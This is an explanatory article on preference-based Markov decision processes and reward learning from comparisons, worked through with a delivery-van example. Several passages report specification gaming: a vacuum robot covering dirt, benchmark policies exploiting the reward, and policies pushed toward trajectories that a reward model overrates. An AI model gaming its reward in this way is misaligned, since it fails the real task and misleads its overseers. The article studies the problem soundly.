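# Preference-based Markov decision processes: reinforcement learning when no reward is observed

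## What does reinforcement learning use a reward for?

A preference-based Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a problem in which an agent makes a series of decisions, receives no score for them, and has to find out what someone wants by asking. Usually, the agent asks which of two attempts at the task is better. The model is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The standard model in that field is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action. The preference-based version replaces the reward with questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the basis of the methods it surveys, which developers use to fine-tune large language models, among other things. This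 section describes the standard model first, because what is lost by removing the reward depends on what the reward was used for.

### The standard model

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which is a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state (this move is called a transition) and produces a reward, which is always a single number. The agent observes the new state and the reward, then chooses its next action.

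The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. The calculation of the reward is also part of the environment, even when the agent knows exactly how it works. This is because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change the reward at will would no longer have a task to do.

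Formally, Kaufmann and colleagues define an MDP by six items:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s
- a probability distribution over initial states
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the probability of each next state does not depend on anything that happened earlier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The position of a ball in flight does not meet this requirement, since a rising ball and a falling ball can pass through the same point. Position and velocity together come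 much closer to meeting it.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and someone then has to rescue and recharge the robot, which gives a reward of −3. The MDP is complete once we specify the probabilities of changes in battery level and the average numbers of cans collected by searching and by waiting.

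A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. A continuous part of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards possibly discounted:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while distant rewards count almost in full when γ is near 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

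A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. (Some policies depend on the whole history instead of the present state alone.) The same policy can produce both good and poor trajectories, because the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices may all involve chance. The agent therefore tries to maximise the expected return, J(π), which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

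The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The Bellman equation expresses V(s) recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to estimate these values from experience.

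### Goal, credit and measurement

The reward's most obvious use is to define the goal. States, actions and transitions describe what can happen, but not which outcomes are better. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the reward hypothesis, the field's working assumption that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In chess, the natural signal is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. In a maze, it is often −1 per step, so that the best policy is the quickest way out.

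Small changes in the rewards can change the goal. Suppose the designer of the maze gives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every run that escapes then has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the agent has no reason to hurry. Similarly, if the can-collecting robot's reward for being rescued is changed from −3 to 0, going home to recharge is never the best action, because a robot with a flat battery is rescued and fully charged without a penalty.

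The reward also lets a learning algorithm assign credit to single steps. Suppose an episode has five steps with rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, and γ is 0.5. Working backwards, the return from the last step is 2, from the fourth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, from the third 8, from the second 6, and from the first −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The first action therefore had a negative reward but a positive return. One episode is not enough to show whether that action caused the later rewards, so the algorithm averages returns over many episodes in which the agent tries different actions in the same state. Because every step has a reward, this episode gives the algorithm five pieces of evidence, whereas a single judgment at the end would give it one.

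How much a reward helps an agent learn depends on how often it differs from zero. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a difficult case in which the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Until then it has nothing to learn from, so it keeps acting at random until it reaches the goal by luck. Designers may add rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping, but these can interfere with the goal. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture many pieces and still lose the game.

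Finally, the reward provides a common measure of performance. Researchers can estimate how good a policy is by averaging its returns over many episodes, and this average tends towards J(π) as the number of episodes grows. Two laboratories can therefore compare their algorithms without watching the agent or agreeing on what good behaviour looks like. Kaufmann and colleagues list evaluating an agent whose reward function is unknown among the difficulties specific to learning from human feedback.

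### Why a designer may be unable to write the reward down

A reward is easy to write for chess or any game with a score, but there is no ready formula for a household robot or a car in city traffic. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four problems with designing one. First, the agent may maximise the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two purposes can conflict. Third, some events, such as the death of a patient, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer has to choose and justify a finite one. Fourth, when there are several objectives, the designer must specify how to trade them off,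 even though nobody may know the right trade-off.

Even experts seem to design flawed rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts at work and identified one cause. The experts judged how good each action was in each state separately, whereas the algorithms maximise the sum of the rewards, so a reward function whose individual values look sensible can still specify the wrong task.

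Benchmark rewards have the same problem, even though their designers have every reason to get them right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined simulated robots on two tasks, walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the only two human raters, both co-authors of the paper, judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand that earned a comparable reward. One hopped along facing backwards, and the other rocked in place, which is clearly not walking. In another task, scratching a patient's itch, a policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

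Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to the specification of the task, not to the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. That seems right, and it means that a better algorithm will not help. Having a language model write the specification has not reliably solved the problem so far either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a model extremely detailed descriptions of the intended rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. The reward functions it wrote were often no closer to the intended ones than those it wrote with no description of the reward.

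The preference-based approach is attractive because people who cannot write down a reward can often still recognise a good result.

### A delivery with two routes

For example, a program chooses the route for a van with one parcel to deliver. The parcel can arrive fast (A), slowly (B) or broken (C). The program can choose a risky route, which is a short cut over bad roads, or a safe route along the main road.

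| Ending | Return | Probability, risky route | Probability, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B (slow) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (broken parcel) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

As an MDP, this problem has one starting state, the depot, with two actions, and each episode ends after a single transition. The reward comes at the end of the episode, so it depends on the next state as well as the action, which is a common variant of the definition above. Because each episode has only one reward, discounting has no effect and the return equals that reward.

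When the reward is known, we can calculate which route is best. The risky route has an expected return of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and the safe route has an expected return of 1. A policy that takes the risky route with probability p earns 1 + 0.2p on average, which is largest at p = 1, so the best policy always takes the risky route. This policy would remain the best as long as the short cut ended in A more than half the time.

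An agent that did not know the probabilities could still learn this by driving. A single risky trip brings either 2 or 0, so it can't reveal the average. Over a hundred risky trips, the average return will typically be within about 0.1 of 1.2, close enough to distinguish it from 1 with fair confidence. The agent only needs to average the returns, which requires no understanding of parcels or customers.

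When the reward is hidden, the van drives the same roads and the parcels arrive in the same three conditions, but the agent receives no number. Instead, it can question an oracle, the field's word for whatever answers the agent's questions. Here the oracle is the firm's dispatcher, who knows what a fast delivery is worth and what a broken parcel costs, but will only say which of two endings, such as A and B, is better. The question is called a query and the answer is called a label. The agent can still count endings, and after enough trips it will know that the short cut breaks four parcels in ten. It can also ask the dispatcher to compare any two of A, B and C as often as it likes. But it can no longer take an average, because a label such as "A" is not a number.

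## How is a preference-based Markov decision process defined?

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) calls an MDP without its reward function an MDP\R. The other five items of the standard definition remain. For the delivery van, they specify the depot, the two routes, the three endings and the chance of each ending on each route, but not what the firm wants.

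Abbeel and Ng made up for the missing reward by adding an expert's demonstrations. Their example was motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, choice of lane and much else. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. A preference-based MDP instead adds judgements about which trajectories are better. Researchers agree on this but differ on where the judgements come from, whether they reflect a hidden reward, and what counts as the best policy.

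### Five versions of the definition

Wirth and colleagues define the problem by six items, (S, A, µ, δ, γ, ρ). The first five form an MDP\R, with µ for the initial states and δ for the transitions. The sixth, ρ, gives the probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It is a probability because experts make mistakes and may answer differently when shown the same pair again. The agent has no access to ρ and receives only a finite set of preferences sampled from it. Many algorithms simplify the problem by ignoring the noise, or by assuming that the expert always strictly prefers one of the two trajectories, which excludes pairs the expert cannot compare.

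Since there is no return to maximise, Wirth and colleagues state the objective through the probabilities of trajectories. A policy π produces the trajectory τ with probability

Pr(τ) = µ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

A policy satisfies the preference τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it makes τ₁ more probable than τ₂. Even a tiny margin meets this condition, so the agent looks for the policy that maximises Pr(τ₁) − Pr(τ₂). With several preferences, it maximises a weighted sum of these differences.

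Suppose the van takes the risky route with probability p. This produces A (fast) with probability 0.6p, B (slow) with probability 1 − p and C (broken parcel) with probability 0.4p. If the dispatcher has said A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C, the three differences in probability are 1.6p − 1, 1 − 1.4p and 0.2p. The difference for B ≻ C shrinks as p increases, while the other two grow. With equal weights the sum is 0.4p, so the van should always take the risky route. But if B ≻ C counts double, the sum becomes 1 − p, and the van should always take the safe route.

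The weights therefore partly replace the sizes of the rewards. Wirth and colleagues note that preferences about dangerous trajectories might deserve more weight, but every algorithm they surveyed used equal weights. Many of those algorithms first fit a trajectory utility, which assigns a number to each whole trajectory, and then maximise its expected value much as they would a return.

Kaufmann and colleagues define the setting through an oracle, whose label lᵢ for each query qᵢ gives some information about the reward. Most commonly, the query is a pair of trajectories or segments and the label indicates which is better. This definition presumes that a reward exists, since the labels are about it. It also separates querying from acting, so the van can keep driving while the dispatcher considers a query. It does not specify how a label depends on the reward, so researchers have to add a response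 model, which gives the probability of each label for any given reward. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, build a response model into the definition. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their environment is an MDP without a reward in which every episode lasts H steps. Alongside it is a comparison oracle, which takes two trajectories and answers that the first is better with probability

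σ(r\*(τ₁) − r\*(τ₂)).

Here r\* is the hidden return and σ is the link function, which turns a difference in return into the probability of a preference. The dispatcher would prefer A to B with probability σ(2 − 1) = σ(1), B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2). The agent succeeds if it finds an ε-optimal policy, whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If the van takes the risky route with probability p, its expected return is 1 + 0.2p. The best possible is 1.2, so any policy that takes the risky route at least half the time is 0.1-optimal.

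The oracle compares only trajectories that the agent has produced. Wang and colleagues impose this condition because people may find it hard to judge artificial examples, such as screens of random pixels. As a result, the van's program cannot query the oracle about how bad a broken parcel is until a parcel has broken on one of its own trips. This is one reason to count interactions with the environment (the sample complexity) separately from questions to the oracle (the query complexity).

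The same paper also covers general preferences, which need not come from a hidden return. A table M lists, for every pair of trajectories, the probability that the labeller prefers the first. This table can contain a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No assignment of returns can reproduce such a cycle under an ordinary link function. The highest expected return is then undefined, so the target becomes a von Neumann winner, which is a policy, possibly randomised, that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons.

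*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) gives a definition with neither a reward nor noise. It adds to the MDP\R a preorder over trajectories, which is a relation "at least as good as" under which every trajectory is at least as good as itself, and if τ₁ is at least as good as τ₂ and τ₂ is at least as good as τ₃, then τ₁ is at least as good as τ₃. Some pairs may have no ranking. For example, a dispatcher may be indifferent between two punctual deliveries, which makes them equivalent, but have no view on whether a late parcel is worse than a punctual one with a dented box, which makes those two incomparable.

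Drago and colleagues also define a utility-based MDP, which assigns a list of numbers to each trajectory, and a reward-based MDP, which assigns a list of numbers to each step. They use lists because a single number would rank every pair of trajectories, while a preorder can leave some pairs unranked. Rewards are the easiest of the three to compute with, and the preorder is the most expressive. They compare policies using a form of dominance that depends only on the preorder. They study what can be computed once the preorder is known, and leave efficient learning algorithms to future work.

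The table M can contain cycles, which a preorder cannot. But M must give a probability for every pair, so unlike a preorder, it can't distinguish pairs that can't be compared from pairs that are equally good. Both would normally appear as 0.5, which is how some of the algorithms surveyed by Wirth and colleagues handle them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) uses the name "preference-based MDP" for a different object, in which the agent compares options within a state instead of whole trajectories. At each step, the agent picks two of K available options, called arms. This pair is its action, so there are K² actions. The pair influences which state comes next, and the agent immediately receives a label showing which option won. In every episode, after the agent has chosen its policy, the environment picks new preference probabilities,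 which may be the least favorable to the agent, so there is no fixed ranking of the options to learn.

The agent also incurs a loss at each step, which it never sees and which depends on the preference probabilities. Tsuchiya and colleagues compute the loss from Borda scores, where an option's score depends on its average chance of beating an option drawn at random. The agent succeeds if its regret is low, meaning that its total loss over all episodes is not much greater than that of the single best policy chosen with hindsight. If the dispatcher cared about speed on seventy mornings and safety on thirty, the agent would be compared with the best fixed policy for the whole hundred, since no agent could be expected to guess the dispatcher's priority each morning.

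The table compares the treatment of preferences only. The transition probabilities may be known or unknown to the agent.

| Definition | Hidden | Observed | Is a reward presumed? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues | The probability ρ of each preference | A sample of preferences between trajectories | No, though many algorithms fit a utility | Better trajectories are more probable than worse ones |
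| Kaufmann and colleagues | The reward function | Labels for the agent's queries | Yes | High expected return |
| Wang and colleagues, utility-based | The return r\* | Noisy comparisons of trajectories the agent produced | Yes | Expected return within ε of the best |
| Wang and colleagues, general | The table M | Noisy comparisons of trajectories the agent produced | No | A von Neumann winner |
| Drago and colleagues | Nothing about the preferences, since the analysis starts from the full preorder | Which trajectories are better, equivalent or incomparable, without noise | No | A policy that no other policy dominates |
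| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Each episode's preference probabilities, and the loss | A noisy label for two options at each step | No fixed reward, but preferences determine a loss | Low regret against the best fixed policy |

Presuming a reward also makes it possible for a label to be wrong. If A has a higher return than B, a dispatcher who answers "B" has made a mistake, and more labels will correct it. If no reward is presumed and preferences are given only by the table M, "B" is just the less common answer. Wirth and colleagues explain noise as expert error, but the expert can only be wrong if a utility is added to the six items in their definition, as it is in most current work.

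### Where the setting came from

The idea of questioning someone about an unknown reward predates the term "preference-based Markov decision process". Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, cite Regan and Boutilier (2009) and Weng and Zanuttini (2013) for methods that uncover an MDP's reward function by interacting with an expert. Gilbert and colleagues object that this can be a heavy burden even for an expert, who has to balance several criteria at once and may have to set many parameters. Kaufmann and colleagues add that such methods suit a reliable oracle, whereas later work mostly allows for a noisy one.

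Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two papers that introduced it independently, one by Akrour and colleagues (2011) and one by Cheng and colleagues (2011). The second was a preliminary version of *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), which set out a formal framework. Akrour and colleagues used preferences to learn to rank whole policies, while Fürnkranz and colleagues used them to learn to rank the actions available in each state.

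Part of the motivation came from chess. Published games carry standard symbols for the quality of a move, from "blunder" to "excellent move", and for the state of play, such as "white has the upper hand". A program can infer from these symbols that one position is better than another, but not by how much. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a study of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, which they call a "striking though telling" example of how arbitrary a reward can be.

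Fürnkranz and colleagues start from a partial order over trajectories, which allows some pairs to be incomparable. Such pairs arise when there are several objectives, since one treatment may be better than another in one respect and worse in another. Comparing policies is harder than comparing trajectories, because a policy produces many trajectories with different probabilities. For this they use a generalised form of stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or one at least as good. A policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it.

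This criterion does not choose a route for the van. The risky route has a 0.6 chance of ending in A, compared with 0 for the safe route, but its chance of ending in B or better is also 0.6, compared with 1 for the safe route. Neither route dominates the other, so both are optimal, as is every mixture of the two. This seems right given what the dispatcher has said, because the order A, B, C is not enough to tell whether a likely gain in speed is worth the risk of a broken parcel. If a fast delivery returned 1.5 instead of 2, an error-free dispatcher would give the same labels, but the risky route's expected return would fall to 0.9 and the safe route would be better. A von Neumann winner would still take the risky route, since a risky trip beats a safe one 60% of the time.

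Gilbert and colleagues, who put "preference-based Markov decision processes" in their title, also assume only an order over episodes. They maximise a quantile, such as the median, instead of an average. The median outcome is A for the risky route and B for the safe route, so the risky route is better by this criterion. If the firm cares instead about the result that at least 70% of trips match or exceed, the risky route gets only C, and the safe route is better. An order is enough to compute a quantile, but someone has to choose which quantile to maximise, and the van's best route depends on that choice. Some businesses have good reasons for a particular choice. Amazon, for example, reported optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services because it wanted nearly all customers to have good service.

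*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) describes the criterion that most algorithms of the time used, which ranks one policy above another if it is more likely to produce the better trajectory of the two. This ranking can contain cycles, and researchers had tried three remedies. Some assumed consistency conditions that rule cycles out, some used voting rules such as Borda's, and some searched for an optimal random mixture of policies, which exists by a result from game theory. The last two remedies reappear in the definitions of Tsuchiya and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

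The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and at first meant much the same thing. Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based in a 2017 paper that many authors now cite as a founding work of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader term. They use "preference-based learning" for learning from relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also includes corrections, numerical scores and comments in ordinary language.

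### Neighbouring problems

Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with an MDP\R. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The expert supplies the trajectories, whereas in a preference-based MDP the agent usually produces them and the expert only judges them. Demonstrations can be converted into preferences by treating each one as better than every other trajectory. But Wirth and colleagues observe that an agent cannot improve on the demonstrations without feedback on new trajectories.

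Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has this limit. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something. Their algorithm finds a policy whose expected discounted total of each feature is close to the expert's. Such a policy earns nearly the same return as the expert whatever the weights are, even if the algorithm never finds them. If a cautious van driver always takes the main road, a program that learns this way will do the same and earn 1. A program that could ask about fast deliveries might find the policy that earns 1.2.

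An adviser may tell an agent that one action is better than another in a certain state, which can look exactly like a preference label. But this agent also receives a numerical reward, and the advice only helps it learn faster. The difference matters most when the adviser is wrong. An agent with a reward can discover the mistake by trying the other action, while an agent in a preference-based MDP has no evidence about the goal except the labels.

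In other settings, numerical feedback exists but is scarce. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues attribute to Christiano (2016), the agent receives feedback on only some of its experience. In early discussions this feedback was absolute, such as a score. In a monitored MDP, every step has a numerical reward, but the agent sees it only some of the time, and the rewards it does not see still count. Suppose the dispatcher wrote the return on one delivery note in ten, chosen at random. The van's program would need about a thousand risky trips to learn what it could learn from a hundred if every note showed the return, but it could still average the returns it saw.

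The dueling bandit is the preference-based problem without the sequence of decisions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, and its choice does not affect which options it has next. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options and learns only which one was preferred. Wang and colleagues obtain this case by setting the episode length H to 1, and Tsuchiya and colleagues obtain it by allowing only one state and one step. The delivery problem is a dueling bandit with two options if the dispatcher compares one risky trip with one safe trip each time.

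A longer problem can also be treated as a dueling bandit in which each policy is an option, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues did in 2013 and 2014. But even a problem with 20 states and two actions in each has 2²⁰, or just over a million, policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Wirth and colleagues note that this approach needs a great many preferences, because it must collect new ones for every pair of policies it compares.

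## What can the agent ask, and how does it learn from the answers?

The van's program needs a numerical return for each ending to choose a route, but the dispatcher gives only labels. Programs usually handle this by assuming a response model and finding the returns that make the actual labels most probable. The response model depends on the kind of question.

### Kinds of query and label

The most common query is a comparison, in which the oracle picks the better of two trajectories, segments, states or actions. Wirth and colleagues point out that the type of comparison affects how work is divided between the expert and the algorithm. If an expert can compare actions by their long-term results, the algorithm has little left to do, since it can take the preferred action in each state. But the expert has to foresee those results. A dispatcher asked whether the van should turn left at a junction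 must know the roads ahead and how the van will drive on them. States are only slightly easier to compare. Comparing two completed trips takes no foresight, but the algorithm then has to work out which steps made one trip better.

A labeller can watch a segment in a second or two, and the algorithm has fewer steps to divide the credit among than in a full trajectory. However, two segments often begin in different situations, so one may be better more because of an easy start than because of good decisions.

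Besides choosing between two trajectories, the oracle can rank several, or rate a single one with a score or a simple "good" or "bad". Kaufmann and colleagues warn that labellers find it hard to rate consistently, because they can compare a trajectory only with their idea of how the agent usually performs. An average trip may earn a high score in the first week and a low one in the tenth. Comparisons reduce this problem, but each gives little information, so a reward model fitted to them can pick up coincidences. For example, if the dispatcher prefers fast trips and most of those happened on sunny days, the model may assign a higher reward to sunny weather.

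The oracle can also change the agent's behaviour instead of judging it, for example by pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. If this happens after the episode, the program has both versions and can treat the corrected one as the winner of a comparison. If the oracle takes over while the agent is acting, the program can only estimate what the agent would have done. An emergency stop is even less informative because it offers no alternative, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other labels. Reward sketching is far more informative, because a labeller watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well things are going at each moment.

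In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave labellers a "tie" button and a "can't tell" button, counted a tie as half a vote for each segment, and discarded every "can't tell". They are handled differently because only a tie is evidence that two returns are close. If the dispatcher cannot compare a late parcel with a dented box and the program records a tie, it will learn that the two are about equally bad.

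### A label as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret nearly all of these labels in the same way. They treat a label as a choice from a set of options by someone who usually, but not always, picks the option with the highest return. To apply the idea to a new kind of label, a researcher has to specify which options the oracle could have chosen and which trajectory each option stands for. The probability that the oracle chooses option c is then

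P(c | C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the set of options
- ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call its grounding
- R is the hidden return
- β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the oracle picks the best option

When an option stands for several possible trajectories, their average return replaces R(ψ(c)). At β = 0 the oracle picks at random. As β grows, it makes mistakes less often, and in the limit a label means that the chosen option's return is at least as high as that of every other option.

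The table applies this to labels that the van's dispatcher might give.

| What the dispatcher does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trips | The two trips | The trips themselves |
| Demonstrates a trip | Every trip the dispatcher could have driven | The trips themselves |
| Redirects the van on the road | Every change of course possible at that moment | The planned trip, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
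| Stops the van | Stop it, or leave it alone | The trip so far followed by standing still, or the planned trip |
| Praises or scolds | Praise, or scold | The trip the van made, or the trip the dispatcher expected |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the dispatcher might have given | All trips that obey the instruction, averaged |

On this reading, a dispatcher who stops the van on the short cut prefers a van standing at the roadside to the rest of the planned trip. The program can therefore lower its estimate of all similar trips, as well as end this one. It can also learn from the options the dispatcher didn't choose. A van could obey "keep off the bad roads" by never leaving the depot, but a dispatcher who wanted that would have said "stay here". Since that option was available, the program can infer that the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered.

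How much the agent learns from a label also depends on the options. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. When both paths end at the goal, a comparison gives the robot evidence about the rug but none about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the person could also have shown a path that never reached the goal.

With this approach, the researcher often has to guess which options the person had. If the program assumes the dispatcher could have stopped the van, but the dispatcher was at lunch, it will wrongly count the silence as approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of options can lead to a wrong reward, and that their approach does not cover every kind of feedback.

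Its practical advantage is that it can combine different kinds of label into one estimate. If the labels are independent of each other once the reward is given, the program multiplies their probabilities. The program can also calculate which kind of label to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. This order does not always hold. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and colleagues (2023) in which demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was highly reliable, but less informative when the person was less reliable.

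### The Bradley-Terry model

With two trajectories as the options and β = 1, the formula above becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))).

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the oracle prefers τ₁ to τ₂, R(τ₁) and R(τ₂) are their hidden returns, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference in return. The link function here is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

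In the delivery problem, A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the probability that the dispatcher prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The probability is the same for B over C and rises to 0.88 for A over C. This dispatcher is rather careless, getting about one in four comparisons between A and B wrong. With β = 3, the dispatcher would choose A over B 95% of the time.

There are two common ways to derive the model. In the first, the oracle perceives each return with a random error and picks whichever seems larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the formula above. Normally distributed errors give a similar rule, the Thurstone model. In the second, Jeon and colleagues assume only that the oracle's choices are, on average, within some fixed amount of the best return, and show that the formula describes the most random way of choosing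 that meets this condition. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Researchers also like the formula because it is easy to compute with.

To fit a reward model, the program looks for the rewards that make the stored labels most probable. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The program maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ yᵢ log P(τᵢ ≻ τᵢ′) + (1 − yᵢ) log P(τᵢ′ ≻ τᵢ) ],

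where i runs over the stored comparisons and τᵢ and τᵢ′ are the two trajectories in comparison i. The label yᵢ is 1 if the oracle preferred the first, 0 if it preferred the second and ½ for a tie. The program calculates each P from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward model's return in place of the hidden one. If the model has A ahead of B by 1, the label "A" adds log 0.73 = −0.31 to the total, while the label "B" adds log 0.27 = −1.31. Wrong predictions therefore cost more, and confident wrong predictions cost the most.

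Suppose the dispatcher compares each pair of endings 100 times, preferring A to B 73 times, B to C 73 times and A to C 88 times. The program usually improves the fit in small steps. When the fitted gap between A and B is 1, each "A" label raises the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other answer, and each "B" label lowers it in proportion to 0.73. The effects of the 73 "A" labels and 27 "B" labels then cancel. The best fit puts A ahead of B, and B ahead of C, by almost exactly 1. Only the gaps matter, so the program can set C to 0, which makes B about 1 and A about 2. Combined with the chance of each ending, these values again favour the risky route.

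If the dispatcher always answered "A", no answer would push the gap back down, so it would grow without limit. Researchers usually prevent this by penalizing large parameters.

For longer trajectories, the model assigns a reward to each step and sums them. A label for a segment of 25 steps pushes all 25 rewards in the same direction, including those of steps that made no difference to the preference. The model needs many comparisons to separate the steps that occur more often in preferred segments from those that occur equally often in preferred and rejected ones.

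The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The oracle picks the best trajectory, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The dispatcher would choose A from A, B and C with probability 0.67, and then B over C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

### The learning loop

In practice, the agent usually gathers experience, labels and rewards together. Most methods repeat the following steps:

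1. The agent follows its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of trajectories or segments, at random or because it expects the answers to be informative, and sends them to the oracle.
3. The program adds the oracle's labels to those it already has.
4. It refits the reward model to the stored labels.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the fitted reward where it would normally use the real one.

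While the dispatcher considers a query, the agent can keep improving its policy with its current reward model. This is essential when a person answers the queries, because a simulated agent may take millions of steps in the time they need to answer a few thousand.

Most experience is never labelled, but the agent can still learn from it. Once it has a reward model, it can calculate a reward for any step, including steps it stored before it asked its first question. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a form of semi-supervised learning: the labelled episodes train the reward model, and the unlabelled ones help the agent explore and refine its behaviour. Ten thousand deliveries can improve the van's policy even if the dispatcher has judged only three hundred.

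Learning is difficult because the reward keeps changing. In an ordinary MDP, the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. Here, a new batch of labels can turn a good action into a bad one and make the agent's earlier value estimates out of date. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and rescaled the fitted rewards to keep their spread constant. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero, so that the agent can keep adapting.

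The program fits the reward model to predict comparisons, but then uses it to search for the best possible behaviour. The model may predict almost every stored label correctly and still badly overestimate some unusual trajectory, in which case training will push the policy towards that trajectory. New labels on the agent's latest behaviour can correct the error, which is a good reason to keep asking questions throughout training.

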